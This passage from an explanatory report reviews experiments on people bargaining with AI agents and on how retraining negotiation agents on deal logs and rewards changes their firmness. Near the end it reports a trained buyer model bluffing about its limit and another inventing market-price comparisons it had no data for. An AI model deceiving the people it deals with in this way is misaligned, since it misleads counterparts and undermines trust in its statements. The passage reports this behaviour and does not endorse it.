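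Linking the AI's earnings to a person made more difference to responders. Fu and colleagues call any offer below 50 unfair. People accepted 85.3% of unfair opening offers from humans and 86.0% of those from the AI, but 97.6% when the AI's earnings could go to a person. The AI opened with exactly 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. Rejecting 40 could never earn the responder more, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them in the next stage. So the people who rejected it gave up money in protest, and hardly anyone did that when it might also cost another participant money.

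*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found that participants in a 21-round ultimatum game rejected disadvantageous offers more often when an AI made them than when a human did. Fu and colleagues found no such difference overall, perhaps because an offer of 40 is only mildly unfair. It is therefore unclear whether people would resist a stingy agent more than a stingy human.

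Players also learned somewhat over the ten rounds. Opening offers fell by about 0.9 points per round, with no reliable difference between offers to humans and offers to the AI. Responders became more willing to accept unfair offers, especially from the AI. In the last five rounds, they were significantly more likely to accept an unfair offer from the AI than from a human. Fu and colleagues suggest that experienced players saw a human's low offer as deliberate and blamed the AI less for its low offers.

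A simpler reason may be the AI's memory, which covered earlier stages of the same round but not earlier rounds. Rejecting 40 in round three couldn't get anyone a better offer in round four, and participants who repeatedly saw 40 could have noticed that. Two humans couldn't build a history either, because the software rematched people each round, but human offers varied more. An agent that had learned from rejections in earlier rounds might have given responders a reason to hold out for better offers.

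### Searching for weaknesses

After the last round, Fu and colleagues asked participants which strategies they had used. Those who had faced the AI were somewhat more likely to say they had probed for the lowest offer their counterpart would accept, but the difference fell short of the usual 5% significance threshold. The payoffs are similarly suggestive. First movers' earnings rose by about 0.7 points per round against the AI but did not rise against humans, and the difference between these trends was also only marginally significant.

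Fu and colleagues separately tested the model on every possible opening offer, 100 times each. It accepted 62% of the time at 30 points, 84% at 34 and 98% at 38. When it rejected an offer, it usually proposed giving the first mover 60 points, which were worth 36 by then. At those rates, a first mover can expect about 57 points from offering 30 and about 61 from offering 34 or 38. Since the mean offer was already 38, even a patient search for a better offer would have gained the average participant almost nothing.

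*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested whether people change how they treat an apparent AI when they keep the same partners for ten rounds. Groups of three had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, but all 2,234 participants were human and did not know their own labels. In mixed groups, the players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 2.4 points to the "AI" and 3.3 to the "human".

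The gap barely changed, though it should have grown if participants had gradually discovered how to get more out of the supposed machines. Godazgar and colleagues had also predicted that people would keep more for themselves in two-player deals with an "AI" than with a "human", but the difference was not reliable (5.37 points against 5.26). These results support the view that people offer machines less, but they give little sign that participants searched for weaknesses. They are not strong evidence against such a search either, because the supposed machines were people and had no machine weaknesses to find.

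The players labelled AI did worse, although they were ordinary people bargaining under the same rules as everyone else. A real agent could likewise earn less than a human seller because customers make lower opening offers to a machine, even if the agent never makes a foolish concession. A firm that judges the agent by its earnings could therefore underrate it.

Some language models have weaknesses that people could exploit. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small models acting as sellers often revealed their reservation prices early, against their instructions. A buyer who learns that price has no reason to pay much more. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while humans made strategic concessions. Neither result shows how many customers would discover such habits or exploit them repeatedly.

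Some consumers may push less hard against a machine. According to Fu and colleagues, Shen and Jin (2024) found that people in imagined consumer negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought algorithms were more accurate and better informed. A shopper who believes that £870 is a carefully calculated price may not counter with £850.

### How far the results carry over to a shop

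The stakes in these experiments were small. Participants could win at most $2 in the American Trust game, £3.06 in the group bargaining and 4,000 yen in Osaka, while the two mattress buyers saved £70 and £78. Larger sums give people more reason to search for weaknesses and to tell others what they find. They might also make people less willing to reject a poor offer on principle, so higher stakes could strengthen some effects and weaken others.

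The participants also differed from typical shoppers. Those in Osaka were students with an average age of 23, and 42% studied engineering. Most of the others were online workers who regularly take part in studies. Customers choose whether to haggle, so a website that invites offers may attract more determined bargainers than a laboratory does. Averaging results across ordinary participants could also hide the few people who do most of the damage.

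Participants in the bargaining experiments could send only numbers or moves on a grid, which is probably the most serious limitation. They couldn't forge a document or draw the agent into a role, as the Journal's reporters did. GPT-5.4 had only the rules of the game and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. The experiments therefore show how people bargain over numbers with a machine that sticks to its task, but provide little evidence about what people could talk a chatbot into.

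The AI agents also didn't adapt to how people treated them. In 2021, Karpus and colleagues suggested that machines that learned from their own dealings with people might come to predict less cooperation and then cooperate less themselves. This is close to the worry about retraining, but their experiments couldn't test it because each participant played once and the AI's choices followed fixed probabilities.

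It is also unclear whether people think of a firm's profit as somebody's earnings. In the repeat experiments by Karpus and colleagues, half of the 636 participants read that the AI earned money for an institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game. They cooperated more in the Chicken game than before, but the team attributes this partly to greater caution and goodwill during the pandemic. When Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players might be acting for humans, the gap in earnings was £0.148 per round instead of £0.160, a difference too small to be evidence of kinder treatment. In Osaka, a possible human recipient made people accept more but did not clearly make them offer more.

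Shoppers probably think less about a retailer than people in an experiment think about another participant. If so, the 86% acceptance rate is a better guide to a shop's agent than the 97.6%. But a human sales assistant also bargains with the firm's money. None of these experiments compared an AI with an employee whose own pay didn't depend on the deal, and shoppers may be just as stingy with that employee as with a chatbot.

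## What a record of past deals can and cannot teach

Unlike the AI agents in those experiments, a retrained agent adapts to people, but most of what it learns about them comes from its deal log. The effect of training on losses to exploiters depends on which chats the firm keeps, what it counts as success and how it trains the agent. Some common choices make the agent concede more, whereas under the second premise it would concede less.

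### A negotiation as a learning problem

To train an agent on negotiations, a firm has to describe them as states, actions and rewards. The state is everything the agent knows when it replies, such as the item, the list price and the chat so far. The action is its next message, including any price. Each reply from the buyer creates a new state, until the chat ends. The reward is a number that scores the result. In haggling it usually arrives only at the end, with a sale or an impasse, so the firm needs a way to work out how much each earlier message contributed.

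Suppose a shop pays £60 for an item and lists it at £100, and a buyer threatens to leave unless the price comes down. The agent can concede by offering £80 or hold at £100. Conceding always closes the sale and earns £20. Holding earns £40 if the buyer is bluffing and nothing if the threat is real.

If a share *q* of threats are bluffs, holding earns 40*q* pounds on average, which is more than the £20 from conceding only when more than half the threats are bluffs. At 30% bluffs, holding earns £12, so the shop should concede. At 70%, it earns £28, so the shop should hold. An agent that used to concede and learned to hold at 70% has hardened for a good reason. The worry is an agent that learns to hold at 30%.

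The shop doesn't know *q*. It has a log of 100 threats, in which its old agent held in 50 cases chosen at random and conceded in the other 50. If 30% were bluffs, 15 of the holds ended in a sale at £100 and 35 ended with the buyer leaving. All 50 concessions ended in a sale at £80.

### Learning by imitation

The simplest method is imitation, which trains a model to repeat the moves in the log. For a language model, this means making each logged reply more likely after the chat before it. The shop's new agent would hold half the time and concede half the time, like the old one. Plain imitation does not use the reward, so even heavy losses to exploiters would not make the agent concede less.

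Copying can also go wrong in long conversations. Once the agent makes a move that no seller in the log would have made, the conversation is unlike those it trained on, and further mistakes are likely. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the worst-case number of mistakes can grow with the square of the conversation's length, even when every move in the log is the best one available.

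A firm would rather copy its good negotiations than its bad ones, and an easy way to do this is to imitate only those that ended in a deal. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what this kind of training does. Each action's new share is proportional to its old share multiplied by its success rate:

new share ∝ old share × success rate

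At 30% bluffs, the closed deals consist of 15 holds and 50 concessions. Concessions make up 77% of these examples, so the new agent would concede that often instead of 50% of the time. This is an improvement because conceding earns more at that bluff rate. But at 70% bluffs, 35 holds and 50 concessions close, and the new agent would concede 59% of the time even though holding earns more. In this example, the method can never make the agent firmer, because holding never closes more sales than conceding.

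Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successful cases cannot lower the success rate, but this guarantee covers only what the firm counts as success. When 70% of threats are bluffs, imitation raises the share of threats that end in a sale from 85% to 88% but lowers the average margin from £24.00 to £23.29. Russo warns that a substitute measure of success may not match the real aim, as happens here when the firm uses closed deals as a substitute for profit.

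The shop might respond by training the new agent to imitate only its best deals, say those with a margin of at least £30. In all of those deals the old agent held its price, so the new agent always holds, whatever the share of bluffs. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) analyses a closely related error in models that learn which actions preceded a high reward. When results depend partly on chance, such a model can learn to repeat actions that succeeded only by luck, even with unlimited data. Here the luck is in meeting a buyer who is bluffing, which the new agent can't reproduce by copying the old one's refusal to lower the price.

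### Learning what each reply is worth

Offline reinforcement learning uses the reward directly. Many versions learn a value function, which estimates the average reward that will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. The simplest way is to average the logged rewards that followed that action in that state. In the full log with 30% bluffs, holding earned £40 in 15 of 50 attempts, an average of £12, while conceding earned £20, so the new agent would concede. With 70% bluffs, holding averages £28, so the agent would hold.

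If the log is complete and the reward is the margin, training makes the agent firmer only when firmness increases the margin. The second premise can be true in that case, but the shop should want the agent to become firmer, at least for the sake of profit.

If the shop drops the failed deals, only 15 holds remain when the share of bluffs is 30%, and each earned £40. Holding now seems to be worth £40 whatever the share of bluffs, so the new agent always holds. It actually averages £12, but it could have earned £20 by conceding.

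Training on only the closed deals therefore pushes imitation towards conceding and value learning towards holding. The failed deals are all examples of holding, so dropping them leaves imitation with fewer holds to copy. It also removes every zero from the average reward for holding, so value learning estimates a higher value for holding.

| Training method | Concessions at 30% bluffs | Concessions at 70% bluffs |
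|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all chats | 50% | 50% |
| Imitation of closed deals | 77% | 59% |
| Imitation of deals earning £30 or more | 0% | 0% |
| Values learned from all chats | 100% | 0% |
| Values learned from closed deals | 0% | 0% |
| Most profitable choice | 100% | 0% |

Some older methods combine the two approaches by imitating each example in proportion to its reward. In this log, at 30% bluffs, the holds would get a total weight of 15 × 40 = 600 and the concessions 50 × 20 = 1,000, so the agent would concede 62.5% of the time. At 70% bluffs, the weights would be 1,400 and 1,000, so it would hold 58% of the time. Both changes are in the right direction. Dropping failed deals makes no difference to this method, because a failed deal earns nothing and so has no weight.

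A shop could drop failures from its log by accident. A buyer whose threat to leave was real may close the window without ordering, and a system that files chats by order number would have no number to file that chat under. The shop can learn the wrong lesson even if it loses only some of its failures. When 30% of threats are bluffs, there are 35 failed holds, and value learning favours holding once fewer than 15 of them remain in the log.

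Poor records can also make an agent too soft. A buyer might leave the chat, come back the next day and pay £100 without sending another message. If the shop doesn't connect the order to the chat, it will count the agent's success in holding its price as a failure.

### Replies that are not in the log

The £100 example has two possible replies and lasts one turn. In a real chat, the agent might have to reply ten times, with any number of possible messages each time. A value function then has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had sent messages it never sent. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering such "what if" questions, which are difficult because the answers can't be checked against the log.

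Q-learning, a common method, shows how the estimates go wrong. It calculates the value *Q* of an action *a* in a state *s* from the immediate reward *r* and the best action *a′* in the next state *s′*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and "max" means the highest value among the replies available next. Suppose there are five such replies, each really worth £20, and none is in the log. The model might estimate their values at £14, £18, £21, £25 and £30. These estimates are close to right on average, but the formula takes the highest, £30. An agent that could try this reply on customers would earn about £20 and correct the estimate, but one learning from a fixed log never tries it, so the error remains.

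The error then spreads to earlier turns, because the £30 becomes part of the value of the previous reply, where the formula again picks the highest of several uncertain guesses. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) note in *CHAI* that the problem is much worse in dialogue, since a value function trained on the replies in a log is unlikely to be accurate for arbitrary text.

Overestimation can make an agent tougher or softer. The agent could overrate a flat refusal to bargain, but it could equally overrate an offer of free delivery or a needless discount, depending on which replies are missing from the record and how the model happens to estimate their value.

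Conservative methods limit the damage by keeping the new agent close to the log. One of them, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty during training. In the version Verma and colleagues used, the penalty in each state is

log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) over logged replies

The sum covers the possible replies, and the first term is roughly the value of the highest-rated ones. The penalty is therefore large when the model rates replies outside the log well above those in it. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the values of unfamiliar replies. Another approach considers only replies that a language model trained on the log would likely write.

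None of this helps if the shop has dropped its failed deals from the log. The remaining log shows 15 holds, each followed by £40, so holding looks both common and successful. A conservative method lowers its estimates for actions missing from the log, so it doesn't correct the inflated value of holding.

### CHAI, a seller trained on human haggling

Verma and colleagues built CHAI, an early agent that learned to haggle through offline reinforcement learning. They trained it on CraigslistBargain, a set of dialogues in which paid online workers played buyer and seller for 6,682 real advertisements. At each turn, the seller could send a message, propose a price, or accept or reject an offer.

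The team first trained GPT-2, a language model now far behind the best ones, to imitate the dialogues, then trained a value function to score replies. During a negotiation, GPT-2 generated five candidate messages and the system sampled five prices. The value function scored all 25 combinations, and the agent picked one at random, with higher-scoring combinations more likely to be chosen.

CHAI's reward was 10 times the sale price as a fraction of the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ended in a rejection. This reward would make the £100 shop's agent concede very readily. A sale at £80 scores 8, a sale at £100 scores 10 and a lost buyer scores −20. If *q* is the share of threats that are bluffs, holding at £100 is better only when 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) is more than 8, which requires *q* to be over 93%. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 80%, still well above the 50% that maximises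 profit, because a reward based on price counts the £60 that covers the shop's cost as a gain.

Verma and colleagues tested how much the reward matters by training several versions of an agent on the same dialogues. Each version then negotiated 50 times with a rule-based buyer. The table shows three of the versions, with prices and revenue as a share of the list price. A failed sale counts as zero revenue.

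| Reward | Average price offered | Sales closed | Revenue per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 96% | 34% | 29% |
| Price, with −20 for a rejection | 84% | 66% | 51% |
| Price, with a larger penalty | 77% | 90% | 68% |

The version that asked for the highest prices earned the least, because it lost two sales in three. Fifty negotiations with one simulated buyer can't give precise estimates, but the differences are large. Training on the same log can produce agents of very different firmness, depending on how the company values a lost sale. A company whose agent has become too firm may therefore have chosen the wrong reward, even if nobody exploited the agent.

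In a larger test against five simulated buyers, the version of CHAI trained with conservative Q-learning closed 88.7% of sales and earned 67% of the list price per negotiation. GPT-2 trained only by imitation closed 32.9% and earned 21%. On completed sales alone, CHAI earned about 76% of the list price and the imitation agent about 64%. Offline reinforcement learning produced more sales and better prices, though some of the gap comes from GPT-2's trouble with numbers. In one chat about a flat, for example, the tenant offered $3,000 a month and the imitation agent replied with an offer of $2,200.

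Sixteen people also negotiated twice each with CHAI, the imitation agent and an older system. They used a simpler version of CHAI without the conservative penalty. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated CHAI at 3.91 for coherence and 3.47 for human-likeness, compared with 2.66 and 2.50 for the imitation agent. These ratings measure conversation quality, so they don't show how well CHAI resisted pressure.

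Some of the published chats with people suggest that it wasn't. One advertisement asked $65 for a wireless router and described the price as firm. CHAI opened at $52, went down to $40 and accepted $35. In another chat, a buyer offered $4 for phone batteries listed at $10. CHAI refused, then offered $5, and gave in after the buyer insisted on $4 and asked about rival offers. Much like the agent in the invented mattress shop, it gave way to a buyer who refused to raise an offer. This was sensible under its own reward, because selling at $4 scored 4 points and a rejection would have lost it 20.

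The dialogues themselves may also have contributed to the softness. The workers who wrote them weren't selling their own routers, so they had much less to lose from a low price than a real seller would.

### More recent negotiators

There is some evidence that value learning produces firmer sellers than imitation does from the same dialogues. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) had both kinds of agent sell a used car to a buyer played by GPT-4. The seller's minimum was $12,500 and the buyer's maximum was $13,500, which left a surplus of $1,000 to divide. Over 100 negotiations, the imitation agent sold for $12,978 on average, which gave it 48% of the surplus. An agent based on CHAI, which uses offline reinforcement learning, averaged $13,224 and got 72%.

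This comparison fits the second premise, but the two agents differed in design as well as in training method. An average deal price also leaves out failed negotiations, so the firmer agent may have lost more sales without lowering its average. The log Shea and Yu used, CraigslistBargain, doesn't give either side's reservation price, so they had to infer these prices, and they think this may have harmed performance.

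Some researchers have begun to simulate the full cycle of deployment and retraining. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as the usual pattern in production. In its method, IterPO, a model learns from the log to predict the final reward after each possible reply. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the agent more likely to write replies with a high predicted reward. Because the predicted reward accounts for the rest of the conversation, training requires no live or simulated customer.

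Jiang and colleagues ran four rounds of 400 conversations in each of six negotiation tasks. A small language model played both sides, but only the agent's side learned. In the Craigslist task, the score was the sale price divided by the list price, reduced by 10% for each turn, and a failed deal scored zero. On new negotiations, the untrained agent scored 0.36, an agent trained to imitate closed deals scored 0.41, and one trained with IterPO scored 0.55. IterPO also made the seller concede less often, which fits the second premise, although no human had exploited the agent and the buyer was not adapting.

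The failed deals seem to have contained useful information. Jiang and colleagues also tested KTO, a method that treats conversations that end in agreement as good examples and the rest as bad ones. It scored 0.48 in the Craigslist task and beat imitation of closed deals in all six tasks. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the failed deals may not explain the whole gap.

In the game Deal or No Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. One agent's score fell from 0.52 to 0.24 after four rounds of imitating its own successful conversations. Eysenbach and colleagues had already proved that repeatedly imitating successes can make an agent steadily worse, although their proof concerns agents that learn several goals at once.

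Companies have large logs of real conversations. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, trained a car-sales agent at ByteDance on about 50,000 transcripts of real calls. The agent tried to persuade customers to accept a follow-up on the messaging service WeChat, so it had no price to concede. It first learned to imitate the transcripts, then practiced with simulated customers through reinforcement learning. On the main measure of success, the larger of two models scored 62.8% after imitation and 89.6% after reinforcement learning. The test customers were also simulated, so it is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to real ones.

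*Grounded in Reality* (2025) applied offline reinforcement learning to real dialogues to teach an agent which questions to ask and when to stop. The researchers inferred the reward from what the experts leading those dialogues did, which is reasonable if the people in the log know their job. If a firm did the same with the log of an agent that customers had been exploiting, it would treat foolish concessions as expert decisions.

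One reason to learn from a log instead of from new negotiations is that training is faster. *EmoDistill* (2026) describes a negotiator trained on a fixed set of simulated negotiations that a language model had already scored. Each training step took about 5 seconds, but would have taken roughly 130 times as long with new negotiations and new scores. A shop that experimented on real customers would also lose some sales.

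None of these projects from 2025 and 2026 trained an agent by offline reinforcement learning on human haggling. The most direct evidence is still CHAI and Shea and Yu's version of it, both of which used logs of people playing a role. Predictions about how an agent would change after training on deals in which real customers exploited it still rest mostly on theory.

### What the old agent never tried

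Even if the shop keeps every chat, its log records only what the old agent did. Coverage is the extent to which a log contains the actions whose value we want to learn. Jiang and colleagues explain that if an agent nearly always gives the same reply, its log yields reliable value estimates for that reply and few others.

This could stop an exploited agent from becoming firmer. If the mattress shop's agent lowered its price every time a shopper repeated a bid, the log would contain no refusals. It would show many poor margins, but not whether refusing would have earned more. The second premise therefore holds only if the old agent's behaviour varied somewhat. The behaviour of agents built on language models usually does, because they choose their words partly at random.

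A little variety may not be enough, though. Suppose 30% of threats are bluffs and the log of the £100 shop contains only five holds. There is a 16% chance that at least three of the five were bluffs. In that case, holding would seem to earn £24 or more, so the new agent would wrongly learn to hold and would probably repeat the mistake in thousands of decisions.

The opposite gap appears once an agent always holds, because no new chat shows what a concession would earn. Suppose it learned to hold when 70% of threats were bluffs, and that share later falls to 30%. Its average earnings from buyers who make threats fall from £28 to £12. The log records this drop, but the shop can't tell from it whether conceding would now earn more.

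The shop could look at older chats, in which every concession earned £20, but those might be out of date. Buyers who have learned more about haggling with the agent might respond to an offer of £80 by again threatening to leave. The shop would have to make some concessions now to find out what they earn.

Imitation has the same limitation in a stricter form. Under the rule that Eysenbach and colleagues derived, an action whose share was zero before training still has a share of zero afterward, however well it would have worked. For example, an agent that always holds will still always hold after training on its closed deals.

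Jiang and colleagues suggest widening coverage by telling the model to vary its style at random, such as its tone, length and use of emoji. The shop would learn which style sells best, but nothing about concessions unless the agent varied those too. If the varied agent behaves very differently from the one being improved, training also has to correct for that difference, which complicates it.

### Bluffs that nobody can see

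A complete log also doesn't usually show which threats were bluffs. When the agent concedes, a bluffer and an honest buyer both pay £80, so the 50 concessions reveal nothing about the share of bluffs. The cases where the agent held its price reveal more, because a buyer who threatened to leave and then paid £100 was bluffing. But a buyer who left may also have been bluffing and been too proud to come back.

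If honest buyers and exploiters write the same words, the agent can't tell them apart, so it learns one value for holding its price and one for conceding, whichever kind of buyer it faces. Training can therefore lead it to charge honest buyers more because of how exploiters behave, as the third premise predicts, or to give bluffers a discount because most buyers are honest.

An agent that could recognise bluffs would hold its price against bluffers and concede to everyone else. At 30% bluffs it would earn £26 per threat, compared with £20 from the best uniform policy. At 70% it would earn £34 instead of £28. Telling the buyers apart would add £6 per threat in both cases, and honest buyers would get their £80 price. More chats of the same kind would not teach the agent to do this. The log would need to include a clue that differs between the two groups, such as a link to a rival's offer that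 the shop can check.

Transcripts of human sellers may also leave out clues that a good seller notices. Suppose 30% of all threats are bluffs, but a seller on the phone can often hear a bluffing buyer hesitate and holds mainly in those cases. If 80% of the threats the seller resists are bluffs, holding earns £32 on average in the transcripts. An agent trained on the text alone would learn to hold against every threat and would earn £12 on average. Keeping every failed call would not prevent this, because the transcripts would still leave out the seller's reason for holding.

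## When training on outcomes makes an agent concede less

The third premise is that retraining tends to harden agents. An agent has hardened if it learns from transcripts to hold its price against every threat. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers trained agents on the results of their negotiations. Most of the agents became tougher, and a few of these also closed more deals, but some agents became softer.

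### Measuring hardening

To show that an agent has hardened, a firm has to compare the old and new versions against the same counterpart behaviour. The invented mattress shop could give both versions the same script of bids, or have both negotiate with a simulated buyer whose policy stays fixed. Averages from daily trading aren't enough, because if shoppers start opening at £500 instead of £800, the agent may refuse more of them even though nobody has changed it.

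Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give formulas for most of what the shop would want to compare. They measure a seller's opening offer as a multiple of its reservation price, so asking £940 for a mattress with a floor of £850 scores 1.11. The concession rate is the share of its remaining room that the seller gives up in one round:

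(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁) / (*p*ₜ − *s*)

Here *p*ₜ is the seller's price in round *t* and *s* is its reservation price. Going from £940 to £930 gives up 11% of the gap between the seller's price and *s*, while going from £870 to £860 gives up half of it, so the shop should compare the two versions at the same point in the negotiation. It should also count how many rounds each negotiation lasts and measure the share that end in an impasse even though there was a surplus to divide.

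An agent can look tough by one of these measures and soft by another. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than the others, giving up 55% of its remaining room per round. It won the largest share of the surplus, 77%, and had the highest deal rate, reaching agreement in 95.6% of the negotiations where a deal was possible.

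As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other model and got the smallest share of the surplus (24%), yet it also closed the fewest deals (86%). A firm therefore can't predict how often talks will end without a deal from how readily its agent concedes.

### Changes that look like hardening

Training can also make an agent more profitable without making it tougher on an honest customer. An agent that learns what its stock costs will stop selling at a loss and raise some of its prices, as happened in Project Vend without any training. A buying agent might also learn not to reveal the most it will pay. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang et al., 2026) describes SocialRL, a Microsoft Research method for training small models to bargain. In one shopping task, 62% of the buyer's opening messages revealed its reservation price or budget before training, and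 almost none did afterward.

An agent can also become harder to trick without conceding less to honest bids. A shop agent might learn to reject forged board minutes and still take £10 off for a shopper with a good reason. Running the script of honest bids would show this, because the agent's concessions would stay the same.

An agent can also earn more through deception, even if it would accept the same prices as before. In another of Hua and colleagues' tasks, the share of the buyer's messages that cited market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after it imitated examples. The buyer had no information about the market, so it must have invented some of these comparisons. A firm that found this in its own agent would need to fix the lying but might not need to change the prices the agent accepts.

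### A buyer rewarded for its share of the surplus

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of an agent conceding less as it trains. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, a language model, to buy products from a second copy of the same model. The seller's policy stayed fixed, so any change in the prices came from the buyer.

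The products were 930 Amazon listings, of which 128 were reserved for testing. Each listing had a public list price, a budget shown only to the buyer and a cost shown only to the seller. The buyer could send at most six messages, each with a formal move such as an offer or an acceptance. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not learn to profit from a seller that mistakenly accepted less.

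For a deal at price *P*, with a budget *B* and a cost *C*, the buyer's reward was

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

When the budget is above the cost, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. When the budget is below the cost, no deal can suit both sides, and any deal gives a negative reward. Negotiations that ended without a deal scored 0. An offer above the budget, or a message in the wrong format, ended the negotiation with a score of −1.

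One test product was a cologne listed at $70, with a buyer's budget of $56 and a seller's cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and bluffed that it could go no higher. It got the cologne for $30, which was $26 under its budget, and earned a reward of 0.79.

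In each training iteration, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. Training then made the buyer more likely to repeat moves from its better attempts at each product and less likely to repeat those from its worse attempts. Over 60 iterations, the buyer's behaviour went through four phases.

In the first 12 iterations, the buyer's opening offers fell steeply. The untrained buyer had usually opened close to its budget, so nearly any lower opening improved its results. Between iterations 12 and 20, the openings became so low that many negotiations reached deadlock, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher, and the deal rate recovered. After that, its openings fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

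A firm that watches only the reward should worry about the second phase. The reward levelled off during the deadlocks but did not collapse, because a few very good deals made up for the many failures. A buyer that gets 90% of the surplus in half its negotiations scores 0.45 on average, and so does one that gets 50% of the surplus in 90% of them. A firm that stopped training at iteration 15 would have released an agent that scored respectably but reached many needless impasses.

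Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery in the last phase to persuasion. The transcripts show the buyer giving reasons and calling offers final, but the team did not test whether the messages mattered, for example by having the trained buyer make the same offers without them. The buyer may simply have learned which sequence of offers this seller tends to accept. The main text also says the buyer talks sellers down over longer conversations, but according to the appendix, conversations where a deal was possible became shorter again after about iteration 20.

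On the test products, training raised the buyer's average score from 0.013 to 0.766. The buyer conceded much less, and its share of the surplus in closed deals rose from 24% to 84%. It also closed more deals, 92% instead of 73%, and went over budget in 0.1% of negotiations, down from 10.4%.

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained buyer against sellers it had not faced in training. One was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. The others were the original seller with instructions to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 as a buyer.

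| Seller | Trained buyer's score | Its deal rate | GPT-5.4's score as buyer | Its deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.77 | 92% | 0.40 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 77% | 0.38 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73% | 0.23 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 40% | 0.03 | 7% |

The paper also gives lower scores for GPT-5.4 against the last two sellers (0.13 and about 0), but the trained buyer leads on either set of figures.

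The trained buyer's high deal rate didn't fully carry over to new sellers. Against GPT-5.4, a quarter of its negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 9% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. The result most relevant to honest counterparts came from a seller that begged for a better price at every turn. The trained buyer, whose reward didn't depend on how the seller fared, scored nearly as high against this seller as against the ordinary one.

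### A seller trained against that buyer

The same group next trained a seller, which a shop is more likely to deploy than a buyer. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller had one item, three possible buyers and only seven messages to divide among them. The buyers were frozen copies of the trained buyer, so they were already tough. The seller's reward was its profit divided by the gap between cost and list price. It received 0 for no sale and −1 for breaking a rule, such as offering to sell below cost.

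This agent learned in a different order. For about the first 12 steps, it mostly learned not to sell below cost, which it had been doing in roughly a quarter of negotiations. Then, until step 30, it closed more and more deals, but at prices barely above cost. It started to hold out for higher prices only after that, and by step 72 it was capturing 68% of the available gain in the deals it closed.

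The starting points probably explain the difference. The untrained buyer already closed most of its deals, so it had more to gain from better prices. The untrained seller closed only 35% and often broke the rules, so it could gain more at first by making any valid sale.

On the test products, the trained seller closed 83% of its negotiations and captured 70% of the available gain in those deals. Before training, it had captured 5%. The seller improved partly by conceding less and partly by learning to find the buyer with the most money. It made 99.5% of its sales to that buyer, compared with 57% before training. For example, a stroller organiser cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The untrained seller talked to one buyer and sold it for $19. The trained seller told the buyers that it could not go below the list price, waited to see who would raise an offer, and sold it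 to the richest for $32.50.

In a harder test with five more varied buyers, the trained seller still earned more than any other model, but it made a sale only 71% of the time. Two leading models made a sale in 95% and 96% of their negotiations, so a deal was almost always possible. The trained seller's profits rose even though it missed many deals, so a shop that looked only at earnings would consider this a success.

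A seller with a single item loses little by ignoring poorer buyers, since it can sell to only one person. A mattress shop has more stock, so every buyer it ignores may be a lost sale. If the shop used this training set-up, its agent could learn to ignore poorer buyers, which suits an auction better than a shop.

### When imitation and reinforcement learning disagree

Firms often train an agent in two stages, first having it imitate examples and then improving it through reinforcement learning. The results don't support a simple rule that one stage always makes an agent softer and the other always makes it tougher.

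In one of Hua and colleagues' tasks, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. The original 4-billion-parameter model conceded too much in 17.3% of games. The rate rose to 29.4% after the model imitated examples, but was 13.6% for a separate copy trained by reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. The original model sometimes requested all three food packages and accepted one after a single refusal, whereas the copy trained on rewards set a minimum of two and gave up items worth less to it. This fits the idea that training on rewards produces tougher agents than imitation, which produces agreeable ones.

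The same team found the opposite pattern in a second-hand shopping task. Hua and colleagues measured the buyer's offers on a scale where 0 is its target price and 1 is the seller's list price. The untrained buyer opened at 0.04 on average. Imitation lowered its opening offer to −1.21, far below its target, and reinforcement learning lowered it only a little further, to −1.48. For instance, with a target of $209 and a list price of $275, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275, while the buyer with both stages of training opened at $150 and paid $190. Most of the hardening in the buyer's opening offers therefore came from imitation, which can make an agent tougher or softer depending on whom it copies.

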